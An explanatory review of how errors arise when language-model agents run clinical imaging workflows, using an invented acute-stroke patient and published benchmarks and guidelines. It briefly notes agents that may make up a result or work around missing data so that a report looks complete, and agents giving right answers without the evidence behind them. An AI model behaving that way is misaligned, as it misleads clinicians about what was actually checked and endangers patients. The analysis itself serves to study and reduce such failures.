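# How errors enter clinical workflows run by language-model agents, with acute stroke as the example

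## The stroke workup and the agent that runs it

An ischemic stroke is a sudden loss of blood supply to part of the brain, usually because a clot has blocked an artery. Emergency treatment depends on a short series of measurements, most of them taken from scans, and specialized software already makes several of them. A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, selects which other programs to run, processes their results and selects the next step until it meets a goal. An agent connected to the scan-reading software and given the goal of evaluating a patient for stroke could in principle run the whole series and draft the report.

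A mistake in an early step can reach the report without anyone having looked at that step. Acute stroke is a good case for studying this because the workup has few steps, most of the results are numbers, published criteria link those numbers to treatment, and there is very little time to go back and check.

### What the stroke team has to decide

The *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), the current reference for American hospitals, reports that more than 600,000 people in the United States have a first ischemic stroke each year. Ischemic strokes, in which a vessel is blocked, make up over 80 percent of the country's strokes. In most of the others a vessel has burst, and the two kinds can look the same at the bedside. The workup has to distinguish them first, because a drug that dissolves clots can make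 a bleed much worse.

A CT scan of the head without contrast shows fresh blood quickly, and hospitals aim to image the brain within about 25 minutes of the patient's arrival. The same scan gives a first estimate of the damage. On the Alberta Stroke Program Early CT Score (ASPECTS), the reader starts at 10 and subtracts a point for each of ten brain regions that shows early injury, so a lower score means more widespread damage.

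Meanwhile, a clinician examines the patient and scores the severity of the stroke on the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS), which runs from 0 to 42, with higher scores indicating a more severe stroke. The score is useful but does not replace judgment. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the example of a patient whose leg is too weak to walk on, who may score only 2 even though the stroke is disabling.

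Once the team has excluded bleeding and established a disabling deficit, it can decide on thrombolysis, treatment with a clot-dissolving drug (alteplase or tenecteplase). The standard window is 4.5 hours from the start of the stroke. If nobody saw the stroke begin, the window is counted from "last known well", the latest time someone knew the patient was free of symptoms. Within that window, speed matters more than further imaging, so the guideline recommends starting the drug without waiting for more elaborate scans.

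Prabhakaran and colleagues consider thrombolysis possibly reasonable between 4.5 and 9 hours after last known well if automated perfusion imaging shows brain tissue that could still recover. Patients with an unknown time of onset can qualify another way if an MRI shows signs of a recent stroke, but their 4.5-hour limit is counted from when someone noticed the symptoms. One patient can therefore have two correct start times, and which one counts depends on the treatment and the type of scan. People can easily confuse the two, and software probably can too.

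The next step is to locate the blockage with a CT angiogram, a CT scan with contrast in the arteries. The location matters because thrombectomy, the removal of the clot through a catheter, works best for a large vessel occlusion, a blockage of a major brain artery. The evidence is strongest for the internal carotid artery and the M1 segment, the first stretch of the middle cerebral artery. Recent trials found no benefit for blockages in several smaller branches, and the guideline advises against the procedure there. Correctly detecting a clot but recording the wrong artery can therefore lead to the wrong treatment.

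The team also wants to know how much brain can still be saved. Doctors distinguish the ischemic core, tissue they estimate is already irreversibly damaged, from the penumbra, tissue that is short of blood but may survive if flow returns. Perfusion software estimates the volume of each from how contrast passes through the brain. Two trials, DAWN and DEFUSE-3, used imaging to select patients who had a small core and a lot of threatened tissue more than 6 hours after onset. One additional patient became functionally independent for every 2.8 treated with clot removal in DAWN and every 3.6 in DEFUSE-3, a very large effect for any treatment.

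Prabhakaran and colleagues nonetheless use simpler criteria in their main recommendation for late-window thrombectomy. Between 6 and 24 hours, it requires a blockage of the internal carotid or M1, an NIHSS of at least 6, an ASPECTS of at least 6, and little or no disability before the stroke (0 or 1 on the modified Rankin Scale, where 0 is no symptoms and 6 is death). Perfusion imaging can help if it is immediately available, but it is not required. Patients with an ASPECTS of 3 to 5 can also qualify under tighter conditions, including an age below 80.

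The guideline cites a pooled analysis of five early thrombectomy trials, which measured the absolute gain from the procedure as patients with less disability at 90 days. The gain was 39.2 percent when doctors could expect to puncture the artery 3 hours after onset and 30.2 percent at 6 hours. At 8 hours it was 15.7 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The late-window trials showed much less decline with time, probably because their imaging had already selected patients whose brain tissue was surviving longer. But patients can't count on being in that group in advance. Human review therefore poses a dilemma in an automated workup, since the patient's brain tissue keeps dying during every pause for a signature.

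### How an agent works

*Agentic Systems in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent as a language model that runs in a loop and can use outside tools. The loop begins with a goal in ordinary language and some context about the patient. The model drafts a plan, or only a next step, and issues a tool call, which is a structured request to another program. For a stroke patient, that might be a request to an ASPECTS calculator that includes the head CT's identifier. The surrounding software runs the calculator and adds the result to the model's working memory, and the model uses it to choose another step. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal, hits a critical error or reaches its step limit. The full record of one run, including its tool calls, results and final answer, is called its trajectory.

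If the calculator returns an 8, the language model may go on working with that number without ever having processed the scan. Some language models can take in images directly, but Bluethgen and colleagues list specialized vision tasks, along with mathematics and symbolic logic, among the things that remain difficult for them. This difficulty is a main reason to hand the work to tools. Bluethgen and colleagues cite an experiment by Ferber and colleagues, outside stroke, in which tools raised a language model's accuracy from 30 to 87 percent.

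An agent is given only a goal and works out the tasks itself. *AI agents in radiology* (Koçak and Meşe, 2025) contrasts agents with two other kinds of model, using a stroke patient as the example. An early model that accepts images might get a single CT picture and describe a bright, clot-filled artery. A language model with access to records could fetch the text of two scan reports when a radiologist asks, and help with a summary. In both cases, a person has chosen the task and is waiting for the answer.

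An agent also differs from a fixed pipeline, which is software that runs the same steps in the same order every time, with no model choosing among them. If part of a scan is missing from the archive, a pipeline will typically stop or fail in some way its programmers didn't prevent. An agent can look for the missing images, ask a person about them or change its plan, and Bluethgen and colleagues think a good agent should be able to recover this way. They also note that recovery can go wrong, with the agent getting stuck in a loop or making up a result. A halted pipeline is a nuisance but an obvious one, whereas an agent that works around a gap may produce a report that looks complete, and the reader has to check the trajectory to find out that anything was missing.

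Bluethgen and colleagues advise developers to start with a single model call, to use predefined workflows where the steps are known and control is critical (they think this covers many radiology tasks), and to adopt agents only where the flexibility justifies the extra cost and risk. Most of the stroke workup looks like a case for a predefined workflow, because the steps are known and the criteria are published. The argument for an agent rests on irregular patients, such as one who arrives from another hospital with half the scans, or one whose record gives two different times of onset. However, these are also the patients for whom a wrong guess is most likely.

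### The five-step example

The clearest published sketch of an agent-run stroke workup is a paragraph in the commentary by Koçak and Meşe, two radiologists in Istanbul, from July 2025. They imagine an agent with the goal "Evaluate for acute stroke for patient X" that carries out this plan:

1. It opens the plain head CT and activates a tool that calculates the ASPECTS.
2. It opens the CT angiogram to find the location of the blockage.
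3. It runs a perfusion tool that calculates the volumes of core and penumbra.
4. It combines these findings with clinical guidelines.
5. It writes a preliminary report of a left M1 occlusion with a small core and a large penumbra, and flags the case for immediate review as a possible thrombectomy candidate.

Koçak and Meşe offer the paragraph to illustrate how an agent differs from older software. They did not build the system or run it on patients, and it would be unfair to treat their illustration as a design. Still, it is a natural way to picture such a system, and it matters a great deal for errors that human review comes only after the last step.

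Suppose the ASPECTS tool returns 4 for a scan that should score 8. This is a silent error, because 4 is a valid score and triggers no warning. It becomes a propagated error when the agent combines the score with the guideline to make a recommendation. The radiologist who then reviews the case sees a finished paragraph whose reasoning already relies on the 4.

Koçak and Meşe partly address this. In a separate diagram of a radiology workflow, their agent passes ambiguous cases to the radiologist, and they leave the final decision to radiologists. This would help with results that look doubtful, but not much with the 4, because nothing about it looks doubtful. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output too readily. A review only at the end relies heavily on the person most exposed to that bias.

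A workflow can instead include a human checkpoint, a point where a clinician must approve a result before the next step runs. Bluethgen and colleagues sketch an agent for lung cancer screening, also hypothetical, in which software detects nodules on the CT and a radiologist reviews them before the agent assigns a risk category and drafts the report. The review takes time, which a screening program can spare more easily than a stroke team can.

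The five steps also omit an explicit check for bleeding, the NIHSS score, the time the patient was last known well and the decision about thrombolysis, probably for brevity. But step 4 needs most of these items because the thrombectomy criteria depend on the hours elapsed, the severity score and the patient's earlier disability. A real agent would have to find this information in the patient record or get it from a person. The order of the steps is also a problem because an agent that finished all its imaging before alerting anyone would delay the thrombolysis decision for a patient inside the 4.5-hour window. That decision usually needs only the plain CT and the bedside findings.

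### What hospitals run today

Automated stroke imaging is now common. Brainomix (2026) announced in March that its stroke platform was running at all 25 sites of the West Virginia University health system. The platform analyzes plain CT, CT angiograms, CT perfusion and MRI, so it covers the scans in the first three steps of the example. The company presents it as support for clinicians' decisions and mentions no language model. As described, it is a set of older-style imaging algorithms, and people combine the results.

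The closest thing to an agent in stroke care is Viz Assist, launched in October 2025 by Viz.ai, whose software alerts stroke teams to suspected blockages. The launch announcement, carried by Imaging Technology News (2025), describes Viz Assist as a suite of autonomous AI agents. They summarize the patient's case from the health record and recorded conversation, then combine the summary with the output of FDA-cleared imaging algorithms. The company promises "guideline-based recommendations" and says the agents complement clinicians rather than replace them.

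It is unclear how much of the chain this covers, because the announcement doesn't specify whether a language model chooses which imaging algorithm to run, or what happens when two results conflict. The company's later release, *Viz.ai Closes 2025 with Record Scale and Patient Impact*, claims nearly 2,000 US hospitals for the platform as a whole, which doesn't show how many use the agents. For Viz Assist, it mentions documentation, coordination and operational tasks. The three studies cited in the launch announcement date from 2021 to 2023 and concern the company's earlier alerting and communication software, so they don't measure how often the new agents are wrong.

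Independent evaluations exist for single tools. Aidoc (2026), a competitor, publicized two conference abstracts from university hospitals. In the larger study, researchers at the University of Texas Medical Branch compared two vendors' detectors of blocked arteries on 1,557 consecutive CT angiograms. The comparison is useful evidence about step 2, but the source here is a press release from Aidoc, whose detector did better. As Aidoc describes them, neither study tested what a language model does with the detector's output.

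Agents are further into use outside stroke care. Bluethgen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agentic AI "has not entered radiology practice". By July 2026, an "agentic" radiology platform for oncology had reached the Moffitt Cancer Center, according to Pennic (2026), *Raidium Launches AI-Native Radiology Platform Across US Cancer Centers*. AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR*, a trade account of a Royal College of Radiologists conference, gives examples from elsewhere in medicine. A Finnish platform handles scheduling, identification and consent with no human at any step. A Portuguese system has triaged more than 40,000 callers to the national health line, and nurses review its decisions. The speaker who presented these deployments is the chief medical officer of Amazon Web Services, which has an interest in the subject, but the examples are concrete.

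None of these companies, reviewers or reporters describes a hospital where a language model runs the whole stroke workup, and none cites a published evaluation of such a system. This is only modest evidence that nobody is doing it, since a pilot could be under way without a publication. But it means there is no direct evidence yet of how the whole workflow fails. The available evidence comes from tests of individual stroke tools and of agents doing other medical work. Bluethgen and colleagues found no medical benchmark that covers all of an agent's planning, execution, final result and effect on the surrounding clinic. Whether the law would let an agent act on unreviewed results is a separate question.

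### An invented patient

An invented patient will serve as the running example. She is 72 and lived independently until today. Her daughter spoke to her nine hours ago and noticed nothing wrong. A neighbor found her two hours ago, unable to speak or to move her right side. The correct values are these:

| Item | Correct value | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Disability before the stroke | Modified Rankin score 0 | Meets the thrombectomy criterion of 0 to 1 |
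| Found with symptoms | 2 hours ago | Starts the clock only for MRI-selected thrombolysis |
| Last known well | 9 hours ago | Puts her in the 6-to-24-hour thrombectomy window and outside the standard thrombolysis window |
| Severity | NIHSS 16 | Meets the thrombectomy criterion of at least 6 |
| Plain head CT | No bleeding, ASPECTS 8 | Meets the criterion of at least 6 |
| CT angiogram | Left M1 occlusion | A site where thrombectomy works |
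| Perfusion imaging | Core 20 mL, 110 mL short of blood | A mismatch of 90 mL, or a ratio of 5.5: much tissue left to save |

She should clearly have a thrombectomy, and the team should move quickly. She meets every condition of the late-window recommendation, which Prabhakaran and colleagues give their strongest grade.

The case for thrombolysis is less clear. The standard window closed four and a half hours ago. At nine hours, she is at the limit of the extended window for patients with favorable perfusion imaging, and the workup will push her past it. In the EXTEND trial, which tested alteplase in that window, more patients recovered well on alteplase than on placebo, but 6.2 percent had symptomatic brain bleeding, compared with 0.9 percent on placebo. Most participants had large vessel occlusions that doctors would now treat with thrombectomy. She is still within the time limit for the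 MRI route because the neighbor found her only two hours ago, but she has had no MRI, and the main trial supporting that route excluded patients with a planned thrombectomy. A stroke physician would have to weigh all this and could reasonably go straight to thrombectomy.

Errors in some of her numbers would matter more than errors in others. An NIHSS of 12 instead of 16 would change nothing. An ASPECTS of 5 would put her under a more restrictive recommendation, which she could still meet at age 72 if the scan showed no serious swelling. The dangerous error would be in the times. If an agent took the two hours since the neighbor found her as the time since onset, she would appear to be a candidate for immediate thrombolysis in the standard window, and no number in the report would look wrong.

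## How the agent chooses, orders and configures its tools

To get an ASPECTS or a core volume for the invented patient, the agent first has to decide which programs to run, on which of her scans, with which settings, and in what order. The final report shows almost none of these decisions, so a score of 8 looks the same whether it came from today's CT or from one taken two years ago.

The tests closest to this part of the stroke workup used mostly brain MRIs of tumor patients, and none used acute stroke CT. They can show what kinds of mistakes agents make with imaging tools, but not how often a stroke agent would make them.

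### What the model works from

In *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis*, Erdur, Scholz and colleagues (2026) built an agent whose language model never receives a scan. The imaging tools run on local computers and exchange only text with the model. In that text, each scan is represented by a pointer, a label the model can pass to a tool without having access to the image. This protects privacy because no image reaches a commercial server, but it also means that a model with the wrong pointer can't discover the mistake by looking at the scan.

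The model plans from descriptions of the tools, the pointers and the results of earlier calls. *How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark since updated with newer models, describes each tool in a "tool card" that lists what the tool does, what inputs it needs and how well it performs.

Other agents do get images. *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* (2026) describes MedOpenClaw, software that lets a model operate the viewers radiologists and pathologists use, and MedFlowBench, a set of tests that runs on it. For a radiology case, the model starts with a list of the loaded scans and a screenshot from each of three directions. It can then call 17 basic functions, such as switching to another scan or scrolling through slices, for at most 20 rounds. Beyond the starting screenshots, it receives only the slices it selects through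 these calls.

Five kinds of error are possible at this stage. In the invented patient's workup they might look like this:

| Error | Example | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent sends the CT angiogram to an ASPECTS calculator built for plain CT | A score, unless the calculator checks its input |
| Skipped preparation | The agent runs the perfusion analysis without first correcting for head movement | A plausible core volume |
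| Wrong image series | The agent checks for bleeding on a head CT from two years ago | "No bleeding", which is true of the old scan |
| Wrong parameter | The agent sets a cutoff for dead tissue that suits a different perfusion program | A core that is too large or too small |
| Result attached to the wrong scan | The agent records another hospital's earlier core volume as today's | A correct number with the wrong date |

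Most of these are silent errors. Checking the wrong scan for bleeding is probably the most dangerous of them, because an old scan can't show a fresh bleed.

### Skipped steps in brain MRI

Erdur and colleagues gave their agent a chain of tools that resembles the stroke workup in structure. Some tools prepare the image by removing the skull or aligning the image to a standard brain. Others outline a tumor, and others measure the outline. The order matters because the outlining programs are designed for images that have already been prepared.

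The agent had three tasks. Just outlining a tumor or brain region took a single agent about two actions. Answering questions about one scan, such as the tumor's volume or location, took about five. Comparing scans from different dates took about twelve.

The researchers also compared four ways of organizing the work. In the simplest, one agent had all the tools. The other three divided the tools among specialist agents for preparation, outlining and analysis. With "agents as tools", the specialists called one another with structured requests and reported back. With "handoffs", one specialist passed control to the next along with the full history. The "orchestrator" design added a central planner that had no imaging tools and assigned the work to the specialists.

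The table gives the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from the first version of the paper, dated April 2026. Recall is the share of the required tool calls that the agent made. Accuracy is the share of requested values that it reported correctly. Another language model judged correctness against known answers.

| Design | Recall, outlining | Accuracy, outlining | Recall, one scan | Accuracy, one scan | Accuracy, comparing dates |
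|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.942 | 0.944 |
| Handoffs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.966 | 0.921 |
| Agents as tools | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.929 | 0.933 |
| Orchestrator | 0.954 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.816 | 0.918 |

All four designs scored perfectly on outlining, even though the orchestrator had left out three preparation steps and the agents-as-tools design had left out one. The answer to the outlining task is the location of a file, so a perfect score shows that the agent picked the right outlining program, but not whether the outline was good. A stroke agent could pass a similar test by calling the right perfusion tool on a badly prepared scan.

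On single-scan measurement, the orchestrator's accuracy was 0.816, against 0.929 to 0.966 for the other designs. Erdur and colleagues connect this lower accuracy to the skipped steps. Missed preparation may explain part of the gap, but I doubt it explains all of it, because most of the scans came already prepared from a public collection and only seven patients' scans arrived unprocessed. Erdur and colleagues also point out that the analysis specialist in the orchestrator design gets its task from the planner rather than receiving the user's question directly. This seems to me a more natural explanation for the unanswered questions.

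The agent's failures were more often abstentions, such as "cannot find", than wrong values. Abstentions are much safer, because a stroke team that reads "core volume not found" knows it has to look at the scan, whereas a wrong volume gives it no reason to.

How much the extra planner lowered scores also depended on the model. When comparing dates, the orchestrator scored only slightly below the other designs with GPT-5.1, but it scored 0.820 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.835 with Gemini 3 Pro, while every other design scored above 0.9 with both. Newer models are already in use and may do better.

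Erdur and colleagues' results support their finding that another layer of delegation can lose information. Before any specialist started work, a stroke planner could summarize the invented patient as "found two hours ago with weakness" and omit that she was last known well nine hours ago. The results only weakly support their conclusions that specialists are more robust than a single agent and that handoffs consistently beat explicit messages between agents. The single agent did best at comparing dates with GPT-5.1, and handoffs were less accurate than agents-as-tools on that task with two of the three models.

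### Correct answers with the wrong evidence

An agent can also answer correctly without having found what it is supposed to describe. MedFlowBench tests for this by scoring each case twice. One score counts only the answer. The other, called Strict, also requires correct evidence, which software compares with hidden expert annotations.

The radiology part has three tasks: naming a brain tumor's type from an MRI (495 cases), judging how a brain tumor has changed between two MRIs (139 cases), and describing a lung tumor from combined PET and CT scans (162 cases). For the first task, the agent must give the positions of three slices that pass through the tumor as evidence. For the lung task, it must also give a point inside the tumor. For the MRI comparison, it must answer yes-or-no questions about the lesions.

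Averaged over the three tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.53 on answers alone and 0.24 on answers with evidence. The gap was widest on the lung task, where it scored 0.55 on answers alone and 0.03 with evidence. The agent placed its point inside the tumor in only 7 percent of cases, so it can't have based most of its lung answers on finding the tumor. It may have reached some of them by picking whatever is common in lung cancer.

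Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview showed no gap on brain tumor type, scoring 0.73 both ways, perhaps because a brain tumor is usually large and stands out. On change between two MRIs, it had the best answer score of any model, 0.37, but guessing among the four options would score 0.25. The best Strict score on that task was 0.18.

Part of the drop follows from the scoring, since a score that requires both an answer and evidence can't exceed one that requires only the answer. The lung rule is also hard to meet when the tumor is small. I don't think this undermines the test, because a radiologist who staged a tumor correctly but pointed at healthy lung would not get credit either. In stroke, the equivalent would be an agent that correctly reports a left M1 occlusion but points to the wrong artery. Nobody should rely on that agent for the next patient, even though its report was right this time.

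### Why one call works better than several

MedFlowBench added specialized programs to the viewer to test whether better tools would help the agent. The effect depended on how many decisions each program left to the agent.

One of the added programs, VISTA3D, outlines structures in a scan automatically. For a lung tumor, the agent mainly has to choose the scan and ask for the "lung tumor" label. With VISTA3D available, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview located the tumor in 48% of cases, up from 21%. A smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B, located it in 36%, up from 1%.

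Registration, which aligns two scans so that the same spot in the brain has the same coordinates in both, was much less useful. Answer scores for comparing two MRIs changed by between −0.05 and +0.03. Registration is a standard technique that should help a reader compare scans, so the problem is probably how the agents used it.

Registration takes several tool calls. The agent must choose which scan to move and which to hold still, apply the resulting alignment to the right image, and overlay the right pair of images to check the result. Each choice has to be consistent with the earlier ones, so the chance of a mistake grows with each step. The software often can't detect a wrong combination, because a misaligned scan is still a valid file.

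In *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH*, an agent ran the registration workflow ten times on the same case with identical instructions. Only three runs completed the expected sequence of aligning the scans, applying the alignment and checking the overlay. Some of the others never checked the overlay, some overlaid a scan they had not aligned, and some kept repeating inspection steps. Ten runs on one case do not establish a general success rate for registration, and a run that skipped the final check may still have aligned the scans correctly. But the procedure varied between runs on the same patient, and the final images visibly differed.

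In another failed case, the agent had to compare two brain MRIs taken 40 weeks apart. Each included a contrast-enhanced image and a FLAIR image, which shows swelling well. The agent created one alignment for each type and told the software to apply the contrast alignment to the contrast image, but the software applied the FLAIR alignment instead. The viewer then displayed the FLAIR images, while the agent's written explanation cited the contrast images. The agent answered that the disease was stable, when the correct answer was that the tumor had responded completely.

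The benchmark's developers classify this as the agent losing track of the software's state. I think that is only partly right, because the agent named the correct alignment in its logged request. The software between the model and the viewer seems to have matched the request to the wrong object, and the agent didn't notice, even though the mismatch was visible in a listing of the alignments. A hospital that bought such a system would have to test the connecting software as carefully as the model.

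An agent can also take measurements from a tool that was not designed to measure. In a third case, the agent drew the same box on screenshots of two MRIs, converted it to physical coordinates, and then reported tumor sizes in millimeters and growth of about 119 percent. The conversion function worked as designed, but the agent had not outlined the tumor on either scan. It concluded that the disease was progressing, but the correct answer was a partial response.

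An agent can also replace a tool's good result with a worse one. In a lung case, VISTA3D's first outline was close to the real tumor, but the agent discarded it, chose a different point itself and had VISTA3D draw a new outline there. It then submitted the wrong location. Even with VISTA3D, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's Strict score on the lung task reached only 0.22, and the other two models tested with it did not improve on that score.

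### When the tools are perfect

In most of these tests, the imaging programs can also be wrong, so it is difficult to tell which errors come from the agent. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem in one part of their benchmark by simulating tools that always work. They used GPT-4 to write 2,200 patient records, which a radiologist corrected, and had agents carry out tasks ranging from outlining an organ to planning treatment. The records include head CTs, but no agent processed a real scan in this part.

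The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 69.1 percent of the regular tasks, 50.9 percent of the medium ones and 32.7 percent of the hardest. Because every tool worked correctly, the failures come from calling the wrong tool, passing a tool the wrong input or failing to turn the results into the answer the task required, rather than from a bad ASPECTS algorithm or its equivalent.

Agents failed more often when irrelevant tools were added to their list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the whole required chain of tools without a failure in 85.6 percent of cases when it had 12 to 15 tools, but in only 42.5 percent when it had 169. Even with 169 tools, the chains it executed differed from the correct ones by only 1.28 steps on average. Zheng and colleagues infer that agents plan fairly well and fail mainly in execution, especially in passing results from one tool to the next.

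This is probably true, but the agent's choices also got worse. The share of steps with the right kind of tool in the right position fell from 81.5 to 61.7 percent as the list of tools grew. That measure is strict, since one extra step early on puts every later step out of position. Even so, the drop is a good reason to give a stroke agent only the few tools it needs.

Zheng and colleagues also tested agents on 165 real cases, all chest X-rays or brain tumor MRIs. In a related experiment, they hid a tool the agent needed and let it order a replacement from an automatic builder. Of 100 failures they examined, 48 came from wrong settings after the agent had recognized what was missing, and only 9 came from failing to recognize the need for a new tool. Building a tool during a stroke workup would make no sense, but wrong settings are a risk with existing tools too.

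### Small tools or bundled tools

Developers can reduce the number of decisions the agent must make by bundling several operations into one tool. A bundled perfusion tool might find the right series, correct for movement, calculate the maps and return two volumes. Alternatively, developers can offer each operation as a separate tool, which Erdur and colleagues call an atomic tool.

They chose atomic tools, although they describe bundling as the way to maximize reliability. Atomic tools let the agent skip work it doesn't need and make it easier to add new programs. Using atomic tools also makes planning harder, and testing planning was part of the purpose. The results therefore probably understate what an agent with well-bundled tools could do, at least on routine cases.

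Safety checks are an example of this tradeoff. Erdur and colleagues gave the agent a tool that verifies whether a scan is properly aligned. When that check is a separate tool, the agent can forget to call it. If the outlining program ran the check itself and refused unaligned scans, the agent could not skip it. However, the agent can see less of what happens inside a bundled tool. If movement correction failed on the invented patient's perfusion scan, a bundled tool might return only the final volumes, and the agent would have no intermediate result to question.

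### An agent or a fixed pipeline

A fixed pipeline is the extreme case of bundling. Such pipelines are well established in brain-imaging research. *NeuroAgent* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one called fMRIPrep, which prepares functional MRI scans in a standard way. According to the paper, these pipelines work best when the files have the expected structure and the accompanying information is complete. When a folder has an unusual layout or a tool fails, a person often has to step in.

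The NeuroAgent system has language models write the code that prepares each data set. If the code fails, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again. A separate check then tests whether the output files have the right names and structure. The scans came from a large study of Alzheimer's disease.

The paper's conclusion reports "end-to-end preprocessing correctness" of 72.7 percent. This is the share of 33 test cases in which the generated code passed all five checks. Three of the twelve models tested reached this figure. The best model reached 84.8 percent, the figure in the abstract, a difference of only four cases. The checks covered whether the code was valid, called the right tool, used the right input and output locations, and followed the rules for that step. They did not examine the finished image, so "end-to-end" overstates what they tested.

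Each of the three models at 72.7 percent wrote valid code in all or nearly all cases. The most common problem was breaking a rule specific to the step, such as using the wrong label for the scan's direction. In another test, the models had to gather the prepared files into one table and match each file to the right person and date. No model got more than half of the eight cases entirely right. A stroke agent must also match files to dates when a patient has scans from two hospitals.

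None of these tests compared an agent with a fixed pipeline on the same cases, so they don't show that a pipeline would have done better. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare NeuroAgent with a conventional pipeline. The argument for pipelines in stroke therefore has to rest on how the two kinds of system fail.

A pipeline that picks the wrong series because a scanner labels its images oddly will do so every time that label appears, so staff can find the fault in testing and fix it once. An agent may pick the right series on nine runs and the wrong one on the tenth, so a successful test is weaker evidence that it will pick the right one for the next patient. Human experts also vary when they are free to choose their methods. Zhong and colleagues cite a study in which 70 teams analyzed the same functional MRI data. No two teams used the same workflow, and their conclusions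 differed measurably.

An agent's flexibility could still help the invented patient. Suppose her perfusion scan failed because she moved. A simple pipeline might stop and wait for the missing volumes. A good agent could recognize that her late-window thrombectomy criteria don't require perfusion imaging and alert the team with the ASPECTS and the CT angiogram, which could save her several minutes. But the same flexibility would let a worse agent substitute an old perfusion scan and continue.

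The amount of freedom an agent has can vary a great deal. At the low end, Kang, Vorberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scan-do Attitude*, had an agent edit CT protocol settings in response to specific requests, and they report that it carried out the requests faithfully. At the high end, *Towards a Virtual Neuroscientist* (2026) describes a research agent that gets raw brain scans and a goal, and has to plan all the preparation and analysis itself. The stroke workup is much closer to the CT protocol task.

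A stroke service could bundle the routine steps in a fixed sequence and reserve the agent for cases where inputs are missing or conflicting. Each tool should check the patient's identity and the scan's date and type before running. An agent could still give a bundled tool the wrong study, and without those checks bundling would make that error worse, because the tool would return a complete and consistent set of results from the wrong scan.

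## Reading the patient record and computing clinical scores

Checking a scan's date and type doesn't verify the values that come from other sources. For the invented patient, these include the time she was last known well, the severity of her symptoms and her condition before today. She can't speak, so this information has to come from the hospital's electronic record, ambulance and nursing notes, her daughter or the neighbor.

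### The right patient and the right visit

| What the agent needs | Why it matters | A plausible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Every later value depends on it | Opening the chart of another woman with the same name |
| Current visit | Old findings can pass for new ones | Taking the examination from last year's admission |
| Last known well | Sets the treatment windows | Recording the time the neighbor found her |
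| Anticoagulant use | Anticoagulants, or blood thinners, make bleeding after thrombolysis more likely | Missing a prescription from another clinic |
| Blood pressure | Doctors have to lower a very high pressure before thrombolysis | Using this morning's home reading |
| Glucose | Low blood sugar can imitate a stroke | Reporting that nobody measured it |
| Examination findings | Determine the NIHSS | Scoring an untested item as normal |

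Stroke patients are harder to identify than most, because many can't confirm their own names. Hospitals often register an unidentified patient under a temporary name, with an empty chart, until somebody brings identification. An agent that searches by name in the meantime may find a plausible but wrong match and return another person's complete medical history, including medicines. The values would be consistent with one another because they belong to one person, so nothing in the later steps would look odd.

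The two largest tests described here of agents on patient records don't measure the risk that an agent opens the wrong chart. The questions in *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) identify the patient by number. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a tool that can search by name or birth date, but each task supplies the patient's identifier and runs on its own server, loaded with that patient's record.

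A hospital could have a person confirm the patient's identity once and then restrict the agent's tools to that patient's chart. This would fit the "bounded permissions" that Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, recommend for medical agents. But a human mistake at registration would then matter much more, because the agent could no longer see other charts that might reveal it.

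### Two hours or nine

Suppose the daughter spoke to the invented patient at 8 a.m., the neighbor found the patient at 3 p.m., and it is now 5 p.m. The standard 4.5-hour window for thrombolysis closed at 12:30 p.m. if it is counted from 8 a.m. If the agent counts from 3 p.m. instead, it would report that the window stays open until 7:30 p.m. and the team has two and a half hours left. Both times are genuine, and the subtraction is correct either way.

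The thrombectomy recommendation would hardly change, because she would be a candidate for early thrombectomy two hours after onset and is a candidate for late thrombectomy nine hours after last known well. The reviewing doctor would therefore see a correct recommendation for thrombectomy beside a recommendation for thrombolysis that relies on a false time, and the correct one could easily make the other more believable.

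An agent could get the onset time wrong without inventing anything. A triage nurse may enter "onset 15:00" because a neighbor found the patient then, although the stroke may have started earlier. Relative times also go out of date. If the ambulance crew wrote "found 30 minutes ago" at 15:30, an agent reading the note at 17:00 has to count back from 15:30. It is safer to store a clock time with the name of the person who reported it and what that person saw.

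*Voice-guided Orchestrated Intelligence for Clinical Evaluation (VOICE)* (Acosta, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice agent that guides a bystander through a stroke assessment. In a simulation, three volunteers without medical training used it on ten patients played by actors. In one of the ten cases, the system confused the two times and recorded symptom onset instead of last known well, although the volunteer had given both. Ten cases are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

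One published transcript suggests how this can happen. The caller reported that a man had been normal at about 9 p.m. the previous day, and that his face was drooping on a video call that morning. Nobody had seen the stroke begin, so last known well was 9 p.m. The agent still asked exactly when the caller had noticed the symptoms, and said it would otherwise use 9 p.m. as last known well. The caller answered 9 a.m. Under the rule the agent had stated, that answer would replace 9 p.m. and make last known well twelve hours too late. Acosta and colleagues don't connect this transcript with the recorded error, so it may be from a different case.

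The system also had a second language model review each conversation before the final summary. In this transcript, the agent then asked the caller to confirm the patient's sex, which the caller had already given, but didn't ask about the time again.

### Searching the record

Many hospitals now exchange records in a standard format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which stores each diagnosis, measurement, prescription and visit as a separate entry with links to other entries. Lee and colleagues tested agents on 2,931 questions that originated with clinicians, using real records without the patients' names. The average patient had about 9,000 entries. A full record came to about 3 million tokens, the fragments of text a language model processes. None of the models could take in that much at once, so the agents had to search the records.

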